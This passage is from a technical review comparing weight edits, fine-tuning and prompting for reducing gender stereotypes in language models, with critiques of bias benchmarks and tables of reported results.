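The gains persist on natural sentences. With t = 0.05, ΔS fell by 44% in German and 62% in Czech on BUG, compared with 26% and 32% on WinoMT. But the reductions on BUG are smaller in points, because the unedited model's gap there was only 7.8 points in German and 11.7 in Czech.

The best setting also differs between the two tests. In German, the two thresholds give almost the same ΔS on WinoMT, but on BUG the higher one removes almost the entire gain. With the higher threshold, the model is 10 points better with women on WinoMT and 28 points better with men on BUG. Part of this reversal may come from the mix of genders in each test, since F1 scores tend to be lower for whichever gender is rarer. Someone who tuned the edit on WinoMT alone could easily choose the wrong setting for real text.

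### Faults in the benchmark sentences

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, by Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), is the best-known criticism of the benchmarks. They listed possible faults, then checked a random sample of 100 items from each data set except Winogender, where they checked all 120. The table shows the share of items in which they found no fault, and the share with at most basic errors such as typos.

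| Benchmark | Sentences written by | No fault | At most basic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within a sentence | Crowd workers | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, next sentence | Crowd workers | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Crowd workers | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, requiring knowledge | Researchers | 22% | 28% |
| WinoBias, requiring only grammar | Researchers | 38% | 48% |
| Winogender | Researchers | 58% | 59% |

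Correcting the typos would therefore make few of the items valid. One StereoSet item describes a civil servant as either a "bureaucrat" or a "bee keeper", and neither version expresses a harmful stereotype. Another contrasts a mother who is "caring" with one who is "mean". This item can't test the harmful belief that mothers are more caring than fathers, because it changes the trait instead of the parent. All of StereoSet's gender items have this design, and according to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, they cover only 40 target words.

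The two sentences in a CrowS-Pairs pair name different groups, but the groups are often not comparable. One pair contrasts "house burglars" with "women". WinoBias has milder problems. In one of its sentences, a labourer wins an argument with a clerk by being "stronger", which also brings in a stereotype about strength.

These percentages reflect a strict standard, under which one fault disqualifies an item, and the samples cover race and religion as well as gender. Crowd workers who checked both data sets for Nangia and colleagues were more lenient, accepting 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples and 62% of those from StereoSet.

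Blodgett and colleagues also question the target of 50%. Nobody balanced the pairs so that an unbiased model would score 50, and ranking one sentence above the other doesn't show whether a model would ever produce either. If a fair model would score 55 because the stereotyped words in a test happen to be more common, an edit that reached 50 would have gone too far. Llama 3 8B's results on BiasEdit's gender-swapped sentences suggest that word frequency has some effect of this kind.

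A model that chose at random on the 262 gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs would score between 44% and 56% about 95% of the time, so small differences near the 50% target could easily be due to chance.

The faults in the sentences matter less when comparing a model before and after an edit, because both versions are tested on the same sentences. If SS falls from 72 to 55 while LMS stays high, the model's preferences have changed in some way, but it is harder to tell whether the change concerns gender stereotypes.

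### Do different measures agree?

In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) compared bias measures for BERT and similar models and found that many were incompatible. If the measures captured the same bias, a model that did well on one should usually do well on the others. The results depended heavily on the templates, the chosen words and the way of extracting vectors from the model. Even templates designed to carry no meaning of their own affected the results. Delobelle and colleagues recommend testing models on the tasks people use them for.

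In *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?*, Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of only 0.3 between prompt-based measures of gender bias. They raised it to 0.90 by having several language models reword the prompts and selecting the combination for which the measures agreed best. The increase shows how much the correlation depends on wording, but not that the selected prompts are more accurate, because Zayed and colleagues chose them to make the measures agree.

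Edited models show the same pattern. Across the seven LLaMA models that Limisiewicz and colleagues edited with DAMA, the correlation between the percentage fall in a_s and the percentage fall in ΔS is about 0.33, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with seven models. LLaMA 65B, for example, had the smallest fall in a_s but a slightly larger fall in ΔS than LLaMA 7B. Anyone claiming that an edit "reduces gender bias" therefore needs to specify the measure.

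Researchers still use single templates as illustrations. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) compares a model before and after debiasing on one sentence about a nurse or doctor who "works in a famous hospital". The gap between "he" and "she" narrows for both occupations, but one sentence can't show how widely this holds.

### The case for templates and pairs

An advantage of templates is that researchers can change only the occupation between two prompts, so any difference in the pronoun probabilities must come from the occupation. Without this control, the regression that separates a_s from a_f would be much harder to interpret, and causal tracing would be difficult to set up. Sentence pairs offer the same kind of control over whole sentences.

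Blodgett and colleagues also found far fewer faulty items in the sets that researchers wrote themselves than in the crowdsourced ones, which is one advantage of templates. Crowd workers, however, may come up with a wider range of stereotypes and more natural language.

Free text is harder to score than templates. Gadhia and colleagues had OLMo 3 write 19,200 stories about workers, half of them with the gender stated in the prompt. Of the stories with a stated gender, 15.9% were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns, so counting "he" and "she" would have missed them. The researchers instead used a second language model to classify each character's gender. Its label matched the stated gender in 90.5% of cases, was the opposite gender in 5.5% and was "none" in 4.0%. With a template, researchers can avoid this classification error by reading the exact probabilities of "he" and "she"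 from the model.

These are good reasons to use templates to study how an edit works, but weaker reasons to rely on templates alone when deciding whether an edited model is fair enough to use.

### Tests with open-ended text

Bias can be tested in longer text. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) evaluates four models on both single-word blanks and open-ended continuations, scoring the text for bias and usefulness. In one prompt, a new lead surgeon enters an operating room, where all the nurses look to someone. In another, a receptionist is surprised to see a father bring his baby to a clinic alone. The method changes word selection and leaves the weights alone, but the same prompts would work for testing an edited model.

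There is very little evidence on whether weight edits reduce bias outside templates and sentence pairs. Limisiewicz and colleagues' question-answering tests measure knowledge and reasoning, not bias, as do Xu and colleagues' general ability tests of BiasEdit. 2DAMA has been tested for bias in translation, but no published study appears to have tested DAMA, 2DAMA, LSDM or BiasEdit for bias in open-ended answers, reference letters, hiring decisions or conversations with a chatbot. Halevy and colleagues found more sexism in GPT-J's text after MEMIT edits, but those edits changed facts about people and weren't meant to remove stereotypes.

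Results from unedited models suggest that pronoun tests would be a poor substitute for tests of hiring decisions. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) examined hiring decisions for 177 US occupations by models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters. The models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones, and alignment training strengthened these effects. A model could therefore give "he" a higher probability than "she" after "engineer" and still favour female applicants for an engineering job. Lowering the probability of "he" wouldn't correct that preference.

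### Base models and chat models

Most stereotype edits have been made to base models, but most people use chat models, which have gone through post-training. Gadhia and colleagues found that post-training can greatly raise the odds that a model makes a character female. The odds were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage, which accounted for most of the rise, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the base model made a character female half of the time, the final model would do so 76% of the time.

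Part of the first increase may come from the prompts. The base model had to continue a first-person description, while the later versions were told to write a story. The prompts can't explain the rise from 2.31 to 3.14, because those versions all received the same kind. The training data for the first stage don't explain the shift either. They contained only 7.7% more female than male words, and most mentions of the selected occupations were male.

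Differences between occupations remained very large. Across all four versions of the model, the odds of a female character were 8.2 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. A base model edited to balance its pronouns might favour "she" after post-training. Editing the chat model directly would avoid this but require a different correction. It would be useful to compare editing before post-training with editing after it.

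When the prompt stated the gender, post-training also made stories about men more varied in content, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations depending on the stage. For stories about women, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations after the first stage and not statistically significant after the other two. No pronoun test could detect this difference between stories about men and stories about women.

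### Can a model be biased inside when its outputs look fair?

All the scores above measure what a model outputs or which outputs it considers likely. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, also measured internal states, in chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They averaged each model's internal vectors for sentences by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and subtracted the average for sentences by beginners. If e is the resulting vector and h the model's state at the end of a prompt, the expertise score is

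E = h·e / ‖e‖

The researchers then had the models answer 100 work questions for each of 20 professions, five times each, for a total of 10,000 answers per group. The prompts ended with a phrase such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer." They measured the reading level of each answer, assuming that a model writes more complex text for an expert. Adding a multiple of e to the internal state raised the reading level, so e affects what the model writes.

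Fuentes and Mueller report that the expertise score varied with the user's gender, race and income, while the reading level varied with income but hardly with gender or race. They conclude that tests of outputs can miss internal bias. The evidence for gender is less clear than this suggests, because in the caption of their main figure they report no significant differences by gender or race, without specifying which measure. The differences also didn't always follow stereotypes. In Gemma 2 9B, Black and Hispanic women had higher expertise scores than other groups, and white men had considerably lower ones.

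In a second experiment, the models were used to make hiring decisions for an IT job, based on 111 résumés with names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. The table shows the range of hiring rates across the four groups, and the overall rate after adding or subtracting a multiple of e.

| Model | Range across groups | After adding e | After subtracting e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8–50.5% | 74.6% | 24.8% |
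| Gemma 2 9B | 76.6–80.2% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.6–95.5% | 98.9% | 41.2% |

The differences between the groups were not significant. Fuentes and Mueller write in the main text that the internal signals differed between groups, but in the appendix they report no significant differences in those signals either. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the average expertise score ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07. The hiring experiment therefore shows that an internal direction can change decisions, but not that these models had a hidden bias in this task.

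Fuentes and Mueller did not test edited models, but the same question applies to weight edits. The low layers that DAMA does not edit may still hold the stereotype. Belrose and colleagues showed with BERT that retraining a classifier after an erasure can bring back much of the bias.

Internal measures can be misleading too. In Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA erased almost all the stereotypical covariance from the edited layers but only halved a_s. To check an edit properly, researchers would need to test the model's outputs on several tasks and measure how well a newly trained classifier can predict an occupation's stereotype from the model's vectors in both the edited and unedited layers.

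## How do weight edits compare with fine-tuning and prompting?

Developers can also reduce stereotypes by fine-tuning a model, changing its prompt or correcting its internal states as it runs. Weight edits are worth using only if they work better than these methods, or equally well using fewer resources.

### The main alternatives

- Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) trains the model further on copies of its text with the gendered words swapped, so that "she" appears with "mechanic" as often as "he" does. It usually updates all the weights, which is expensive for large models.
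- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them, the product of two narrow matrices. Developers can keep this addition separate as an adapter or merge it into the weights.
- Self-Debias, a prompting method from 2021, first prompts the model to write something discriminatory. When the model then writes its real continuation, the method lowers the probabilities of the words that stood out in the discriminatory text.
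- Fairness instructions tell the model in plain language to avoid stereotypes. They rely on the model's ability to follow instructions, which chat models learn in post-training.
- Run-time projection removes gender directions from the model's internal vectors and leaves the weights alone. SentenceDebias finds these directions with principal component analysis, while INLP (iterative null-space projection) repeatedly trains a classifier to detect gender and removes the direction it uses.

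### LoRA and DAMA on LLaMA 7B

Limisiewicz and colleagues compared DAMA with LoRA on the same nine layers and the same prompts.

| Measure | Original | DAMA | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| a_s (stereotype) | 0.235 | −0.005 | 0.144 |
| a_f (factual gender) | 0.320 | 0.038 | 0.261 |
| ΔS (WinoBias) | 40.3 | 31.5 | 34.4 |
| SS | 71.9 | 69.3 | 62.9 |
| LMS | 95.5 | 95.5 | 89.0 |
| Perplexity | 26.1 | 28.9 | 51.1 |
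| OpenBookQA | 57.2 | 56.2 | 45.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 42.2 | 41.8 | 37.7 |

LoRA moved SS more than three times as far towards 50 as DAMA did, but it nearly doubled perplexity and lowered accuracy on OpenBookQA by more than 11 points. Some of the improvement in SS may come from this damage, since LMS also fell.

LoRA fine-tuning separated stereotypes from factual gender better than 2DAMA did. LoRA kept 82% of the factual gender signal (a_f) and 61% of the stereotype signal (a_s), a gap of about 20 percentage points. The gap for 2DAMA, which was tested on three other models, was at most 15 points.

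The comparison is not entirely fair to LoRA. Limisiewicz and colleagues tried different numbers of layers and directions for DAMA, but report only one setting for LoRA (a rank of 8 and a learning rate of 0.0001). The loss used to find DAMA's value vectors also penalises changes to predictions on general prompts, and they describe no such penalty for LoRA. They also trained LoRA on the same randomly sampled pronoun targets as MEMIT, which exclude other plausible words.

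Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the same model and barely lowered its general ability, so the high perplexity is evidence against this particular LoRA run rather than against fine-tuning in general.

### BiasEdit and four older methods

Xu and colleagues compared BiasEdit with CDA, SentenceDebias, INLP and Self-Debias. The table shows the stereotype score (SS) on the gender part of StereoSet, with the change in language modeling score (LMS) in brackets.

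| Method | GPT2-medium | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.58 | 69.25 | 70.19 | 72.25 |
| CDA | 63.29 (−0.21) | – | – | – |
| SentenceDebias | 67.99 (+0.29) | 68.86 (−2.65) | 68.36 (−0.61) | 68.55 (−0.22) |
| INLP | 63.17 (−5.15) | 52.17 (−12.50) | 69.22 (+0.35) | 68.17 (−1.43) |
| Self-Debias | 60.28 (−3.47) | 65.70 (−35.93) | 61.79 (−39.28) | 65.46 (−40.04) |
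| BiasEdit | 49.42 (−8.82) | 48.59 (−4.78) | 46.24 (−8.81) | 49.18 (−13.42) |

BiasEdit comes closest to 50 on all four models. But it almost certainly computes its edits from the labelled test pairs, and going by Xu and colleagues' descriptions, none of the other methods uses those pairs. This may explain much of its lead.

BiasEdit's lead is less consistent on the gender part of CrowS-Pairs.

| Method | GPT2-medium | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Llama 3 8B |
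|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.46 | 63.54 | 65.62 | 62.50 |
| CDA | 51.04 | – | – | – |
| SentenceDebias | 56.33 | 60.42 | 61.46 | 60.42 |
| INLP | 47.92 | 63.57 | 59.38 | 56.25 |
| Self-Debias | 50.00 | 56.25 | 41.67 | 44.79 |
| BiasEdit | 53.08 | 52.81 | 49.65 | 52.39 |

BiasEdit comes closest to the target score of 50 on three of the four models. Self-Debias, CDA and INLP all come closer on GPT2-medium, but the differences there are too small to rank the four methods. If the test has 96 pairs, as the scores before editing suggest, each pair changes the score by about one point, and BiasEdit is three pairs from the target.

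The comparison omits CDA for these three models, probably because full fine-tuning takes so much computation, which Xu and colleagues mention as a general drawback. Training on swapped text with LoRA would have taken much less, but they didn't include it. The comparison therefore has no fine-tuning result for any model larger than GPT2-medium.

The evidence on prompting is even weaker. Self-Debias reduced the LMS of the three newer models to between 54 and 59, close to the 50 expected from guessing. The method may not have worked properly with these models. On Llama 3 8B, for example, it lowered LMS by 40 points for gender but by less than 3 for race. Xu and colleagues also used base models and didn't test a simple fairness instruction.

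### BiasEdit in other researchers' tests

Two other groups have since run BiasEdit. *Acmite* (Lan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with their own LoRA method on three chat models. Acmite trains an adapter to make the same predictions whether or not the prompt includes a stereotype, such as the claim that women lack technical competence. A second model compares each input with 3,953 stored stereotypes, and the adapter is active only if the input is similar enough to one of them.

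The table shows the gender results. "Ability" is average accuracy on tests of science questions (ARC-Challenge), school mathematics (GSM8K) and everyday physics (PIQA).

| Model | Method | SS | LMS | CrowS-Pairs | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | None | 67.45 | 93.92 | 59.06 | 73.10 |
| | BiasEdit | 71.20 | 74.61 | 53.25 | 57.77 |
| | Acmite | 64.39 | 93.46 | 55.63 | 73.24 |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 67.54 | 93.19 | 57.50 | 68.21 |
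| | BiasEdit | 61.78 | 69.11 | 56.87 | 57.80 |
| | Acmite | 67.02 | 92.93 | 56.25 | 68.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 70.68 | 93.98 | 63.44 | 75.54 |
| | BiasEdit | 68.59 | 71.47 | 61.25 | 67.19 |
| | Acmite | 68.06 | 93.98 | 59.38 | 74.29 |

BiasEdit's SS here stays above 60 on all three models, far from the 46–49 that Xu and colleagues reported. It even rises on Phi-4-mini, while LMS falls by 19 to 24 points across the models. One would expect this gap if the original scores came from edits tailored to the test sentences and Lan and colleagues tested a single edited model on all the sentences. But unsuitable settings could also explain the poor results, because BiasEdit's layers must be chosen well for each model.

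Acmite does far less damage, but its effect on bias is modest. The SS values are consistent with a test of 191 sentence pairs, so its improvement on Qwen3 comes from a single pair. Acmite preserves general ability partly because its adapter is rarely active. On Phi-4-mini, the adapter was active for only about 1% of the science and mathematics questions and 9% of the PIQA questions. With the adapter always on, average ability fell from 73.2 to 68.1. The lower score is the fairer one to compare with a permanent edit, and it is still about ten points higher than BiasEdit's.

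Other kinds of fine-tuning did worse than Acmite. BiasDPO, which trains a model to prefer unbiased responses to biased ones, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's ability by eight points but its SS by only half a point. SynDebias, which trains on synthetic examples, left ability unchanged but raised SS to 74.35.

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, published in November 2025, compared BiasEdit with three methods that leave the weights unchanged. "Logit steering" projects a bias direction out of the internal vectors in the second-to-last layer, and "activation patching" does the same in the last five layers. The third method is an instruction, which for gender begins "Please respond without gender stereotypes or bias".

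The researchers applied each method to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, targeting gender, profession, race or religion in turn. This gave 160 experiments, 40 for each method. They used the part of StereoSet in which the model rates the whole next sentence. The table shows how often SS fell for the targeted type of bias.

| Method | Experiments in which SS fell |
|---|---|
| BiasEdit | 72.5% |
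| Fairness instruction | 45.0% |
| Activation patching | 42.5% |
| Logit steering | 35.0% |

A method that moved SS up or down at random would succeed about half of the time, and only BiasEdit did better. However, its effects also varied the most, and a fall below 50 still counted as a success. The editors also seem to have been trained on the same StereoSet examples used for testing, an advantage the other methods didn't have.

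The result for the fairness instruction is weak evidence about chat models, because seven of the ten models were base models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

The study mainly tested how each method affects types of bias it doesn't target. Across all four methods, ICAT improved significantly for the targeted type in 20.6% of cases and worsened significantly for other types in 31.5%. These figures count gains for targeted types and losses for others, so they don't by themselves show that the harm outweighs the benefit. But on average, targeting race lowered ICAT for profession by 3.20 points, and targeting profession itself lowered it by 3.16.

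These averages combine all four methods, so they can't show whether weight edits cause more harm of this kind than instructions do. Some side effects of BiasEdit were beneficial. It produced the three largest reductions in SS for types of bias it wasn't targeting, but in one of these cases LMS fell by more than 20%.

### What chat models write

Most of the tests above compare the probabilities of fixed sentences. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) instead evaluates the responses of chat models, but its comparison doesn't include BiasEdit or DAMA.

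They tested four prompting methods:

- Self-Awareness adds a warning about a type of bias to the question.
- Self-Reflection asks the model to check its first answer for bias and answer again.
- Self-Help asks the model to rewrite the question without bias, then answers the new version.
- Chain of thought asks the model to reason step by step about how to avoid a biased answer.

They also tested four training methods, including supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Safe RLHF. SFT trains the model on anti-stereotypical responses, while DPO trains it to prefer them to stereotypical ones. Safe RLHF uses reinforcement learning with separate scores for helpfulness and harm.

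The last method, Task Vector, is the only weight edit. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model to give biased responses, then subtract the resulting change from the original weights:

θ_new = θ − (θ_biased − θ)

In describing the data, they say they trained this copy on anti-stereotypical responses, which would make the subtraction increase bias. This is probably a mistake in the text, given the results.

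The bias-free score is the percentage of responses that a language model judge doesn't classify as biased. The table shows averages over four chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek 7B. BBQ contains short questions about two people, and FairMT-Bench contains five-turn conversations. Both cover gender bias and several other types of bias.

| Method | BBQ | FairMT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
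| None | 58.0 | 68.9 |
| Self-Awareness | 66.1 | 91.4 |
| Self-Reflection | 75.5 | 86.5 |
| Self-Help | 88.4 | 76.3 |
| Chain of thought | 81.2 | 95.1 |
| SFT | 56.0 | 73.8 |
| DPO | 62.2 | 73.9 |
| Safe RLHF | 44.2 | 59.5 |
| Task Vector | 82.8 | 74.5 |

On the conversations, all four prompting methods beat all four training methods. Task Vector did much better on BBQ, but it lowered average accuracy by 15 points on BoolQ and 24 points on COPA. SFT and DPO changed these scores by at most two points on any of the four models.

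The bias-free score has a weakness similar to that of SS. In one BBQ question, a person who jogs and a person who uses a wheelchair share an office, and the model has to say who is productive. The researchers used only questions whose context doesn't contain the answer, so a model that always refused to answer would score 100. A model that picked one of the two people at random would score 50, because anti-stereotypical answers count as free of bias.

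The researchers tested general ability only for the training methods, so they can't rule out that some of the prompts make models too reluctant to answer questions that have a clear answer.

They also compared five sizes of Qwen2.5. Prompting worked better in larger models, while the training methods performed about the same at every size. If this pattern holds at larger sizes, prompting is a stronger alternative to weight edits in current frontier models than in the small models used for most of these experiments.

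### Combining an edit with an instruction

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, compared an edit directly with a fairness instruction. Their goal was to stop models from obeying a system prompt that orders them to be sexist. The edit takes three steps:

1. They run the model on 25 questions about gender, once with an order to give sexist answers and once with an order to answer fairly. For each entry j of the vector entering a weight matrix, they measure the average activity in the two cases, F_j and T_j.
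2. They give each weight the score |W_ij|·(r·F_j − T_j)/(1 + r). The score is positive only if the entry is more than 1/r times as active under the sexist order.
3. They multiply the 4% of weights with the highest scores in each matrix by 1 + α.

The edit to Llama 3.1 8B uses r = 0.6 and α = −1.25, so the selected weights change sign and shrink to a quarter of their original magnitude. Unlike the edits in earlier sections, it changes attention matrices as well as MLP matrices.

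The table shows the percentage of responses to 116 new test prompts that a language model classified as sexist. Steering subtracts a "sexist answer" direction from the tested model's internal vectors in one layer.

| Model | Original | Steering | Instruction | Edit | Edit and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5 | 75.9 | 37.9 | 32.8 | 5.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.5 | 14.7 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
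| Falcon3 3B | 50.0 | 36.2 | 23.3 | 21.6 | 14.7 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 72.4 | 68.1 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67.2 | 59.5 | 23.3 | 15.5 | 5.2 |
| Average | 57.9 | 50.9 | 30.2 | 24.3 | 11.9 |

On average, the edit beats the instruction by 5.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.2. Among individual models, the difference is statistically significant only for OLMo 2. The researchers chose from 36 settings of the edit for each model but tested only one wording of the instruction, so a better instruction might close the gap.

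Combining the edit with the instruction has a clearer benefit. On Llama, the edit alone failed on 38 of the 116 prompts and the instruction alone on 44, but they had only 19 of these failures in common. When the two were used together, they failed on 6 prompts.

Human raters saw a smaller improvement than the automated judge did. They found sexist content in an estimated 53% of the original responses, 48% of those with the instruction and 38% of those with the edit. With 40 responses per condition, these differences were not significant.

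The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU by 0.5 to 5.4 points, while the instruction lowered it by at most 1.5. The edit also made some models worse at following harmless orders, such as writing in rhyme or talking like a pirate. Qwen2.5 followed 87.5% of these orders before the edit and 66.7% after it, although the test had only 24.

The edit seems to reduce obedience in general rather than sexism alone. On Llama, it also raised the share of honest answers from 37.9% to 74.7% when the model was ordered to lie, even though the researchers computed the edit without any prompts about lying. The experiment doesn't show whether the edited model still associates nurses with women when nobody orders it to be sexist.

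### Cost, access and reversibility

Weight edits and fine-tuning, including LoRA, require access to the model's weights. Run-time projection requires access to its internal vectors. Customers who can't modify a commercial model can only use prompting, so Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with prompting methods alone.

Edits differ widely in how long they take to compute. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues need less than two minutes to select the weights in a model with 8 billion parameters, though testing different settings takes longer. Run-time projection can take longer to prepare than an edit. For Mistral 7B, Xu and colleagues needed more than two days to find the gender directions for SentenceDebias, compared with five hours to train BiasEdit's editors.

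Once edited, a model takes no more compute to run than the original. An instruction takes almost no effort to write, but it lengthens every prompt. Self-Reflection and Self-Help also require running the model at least twice for each answer, and chain of thought makes the answers longer.

A permanent edit is useful for a developer who releases a model for others to use. Anyone who controls the system prompt can delete a fairness instruction, but removing an edit requires changing or replacing the weights. However, a permanent edit affects every task, while an instruction or a separate adapter can be limited to the tasks that need it.

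A prompt instruction is the easiest method to reverse, followed by a separate LoRA adapter. Edits like LSDM's add a matrix to the weights, so a developer can undo them by subtracting the same matrix. DAMA's projection discards information, so a developer can undo it only by restoring a saved copy of the original weights.

### Results side by side

In the table below, only rows with the same letter are comparable, because they come from the same experiment. BiasEdit, marked with an asterisk, is only partly comparable with the other methods in group B, because it probably used the test pairs to compute its edits and they did not. Higher scores are better for every measure of ability except perplexity. A dash means the study gives no separate result for that method.

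| Group | Method | Model | Change in bias | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | DAMA | LLaMA 7B | SS 71.9 → 69.3 | Perplexity 26.1 → 28.9 |
| A | LoRA | LLaMA 7B | SS 71.9 → 62.9 | Perplexity 26.1 → 51.1 |
| B | CDA | GPT2-medium | SS 65.58 → 63.29 | LMS 93.39 → 93.18 |
| B | SentenceDebias | GPT2-medium | SS 65.58 → 67.99 | LMS 93.39 → 93.68 |
| B | INLP | GPT2-medium | SS 65.58 → 63.17 | LMS 93.39 → 88.24 |
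| B | Self-Debias | GPT2-medium | SS 65.58 → 60.28 | LMS 93.39 → 89.92 |
| B* | BiasEdit | GPT2-medium | SS 65.58 → 49.42 | LMS 93.39 → 84.57 |
| C | BiasEdit | Llama 3.1 8B | SS 70.68 → 68.59 | Three-test average 75.54 → 67.19 |
| C | BiasDPO | Llama 3.1 8B | SS 70.68 → 70.16 | Three-test average 75.54 → 67.51 |
| C | Acmite (LoRA) | Llama 3.1 8B | SS 70.68 → 68.06 | Three-test average 75.54 → 74.29 |
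| D | BiasEdit | Ten models | SS fell in 72.5% of runs | – |
| D | Fairness instruction | Ten models | SS fell in 45.0% of runs | – |
| E | Task Vector | Four chat models | Bias-free score on BBQ 58.0 → 82.8 | BoolQ 83.7 → 68.7 |
| E | DPO | Four chat models | Bias-free score on BBQ 58.0 → 62.2 | BoolQ 83.7 → 83.5 |
| E | Chain of thought | Four chat models | Bias-free score on BBQ 58.0 → 81.2 | – |
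| F | Training-free edit | Five chat models | Sexist responses 57.9% → 24.3% | MMLU 56.0 → 53.3 |
| F | Fairness instruction | Five chat models | Sexist responses 57.9% → 30.2% | MMLU 56.0 → 55.5 |
| F | Edit and instruction | Five chat models | Sexist responses 57.9% → 11.9% | MMLU 56.0 → 51.8 |
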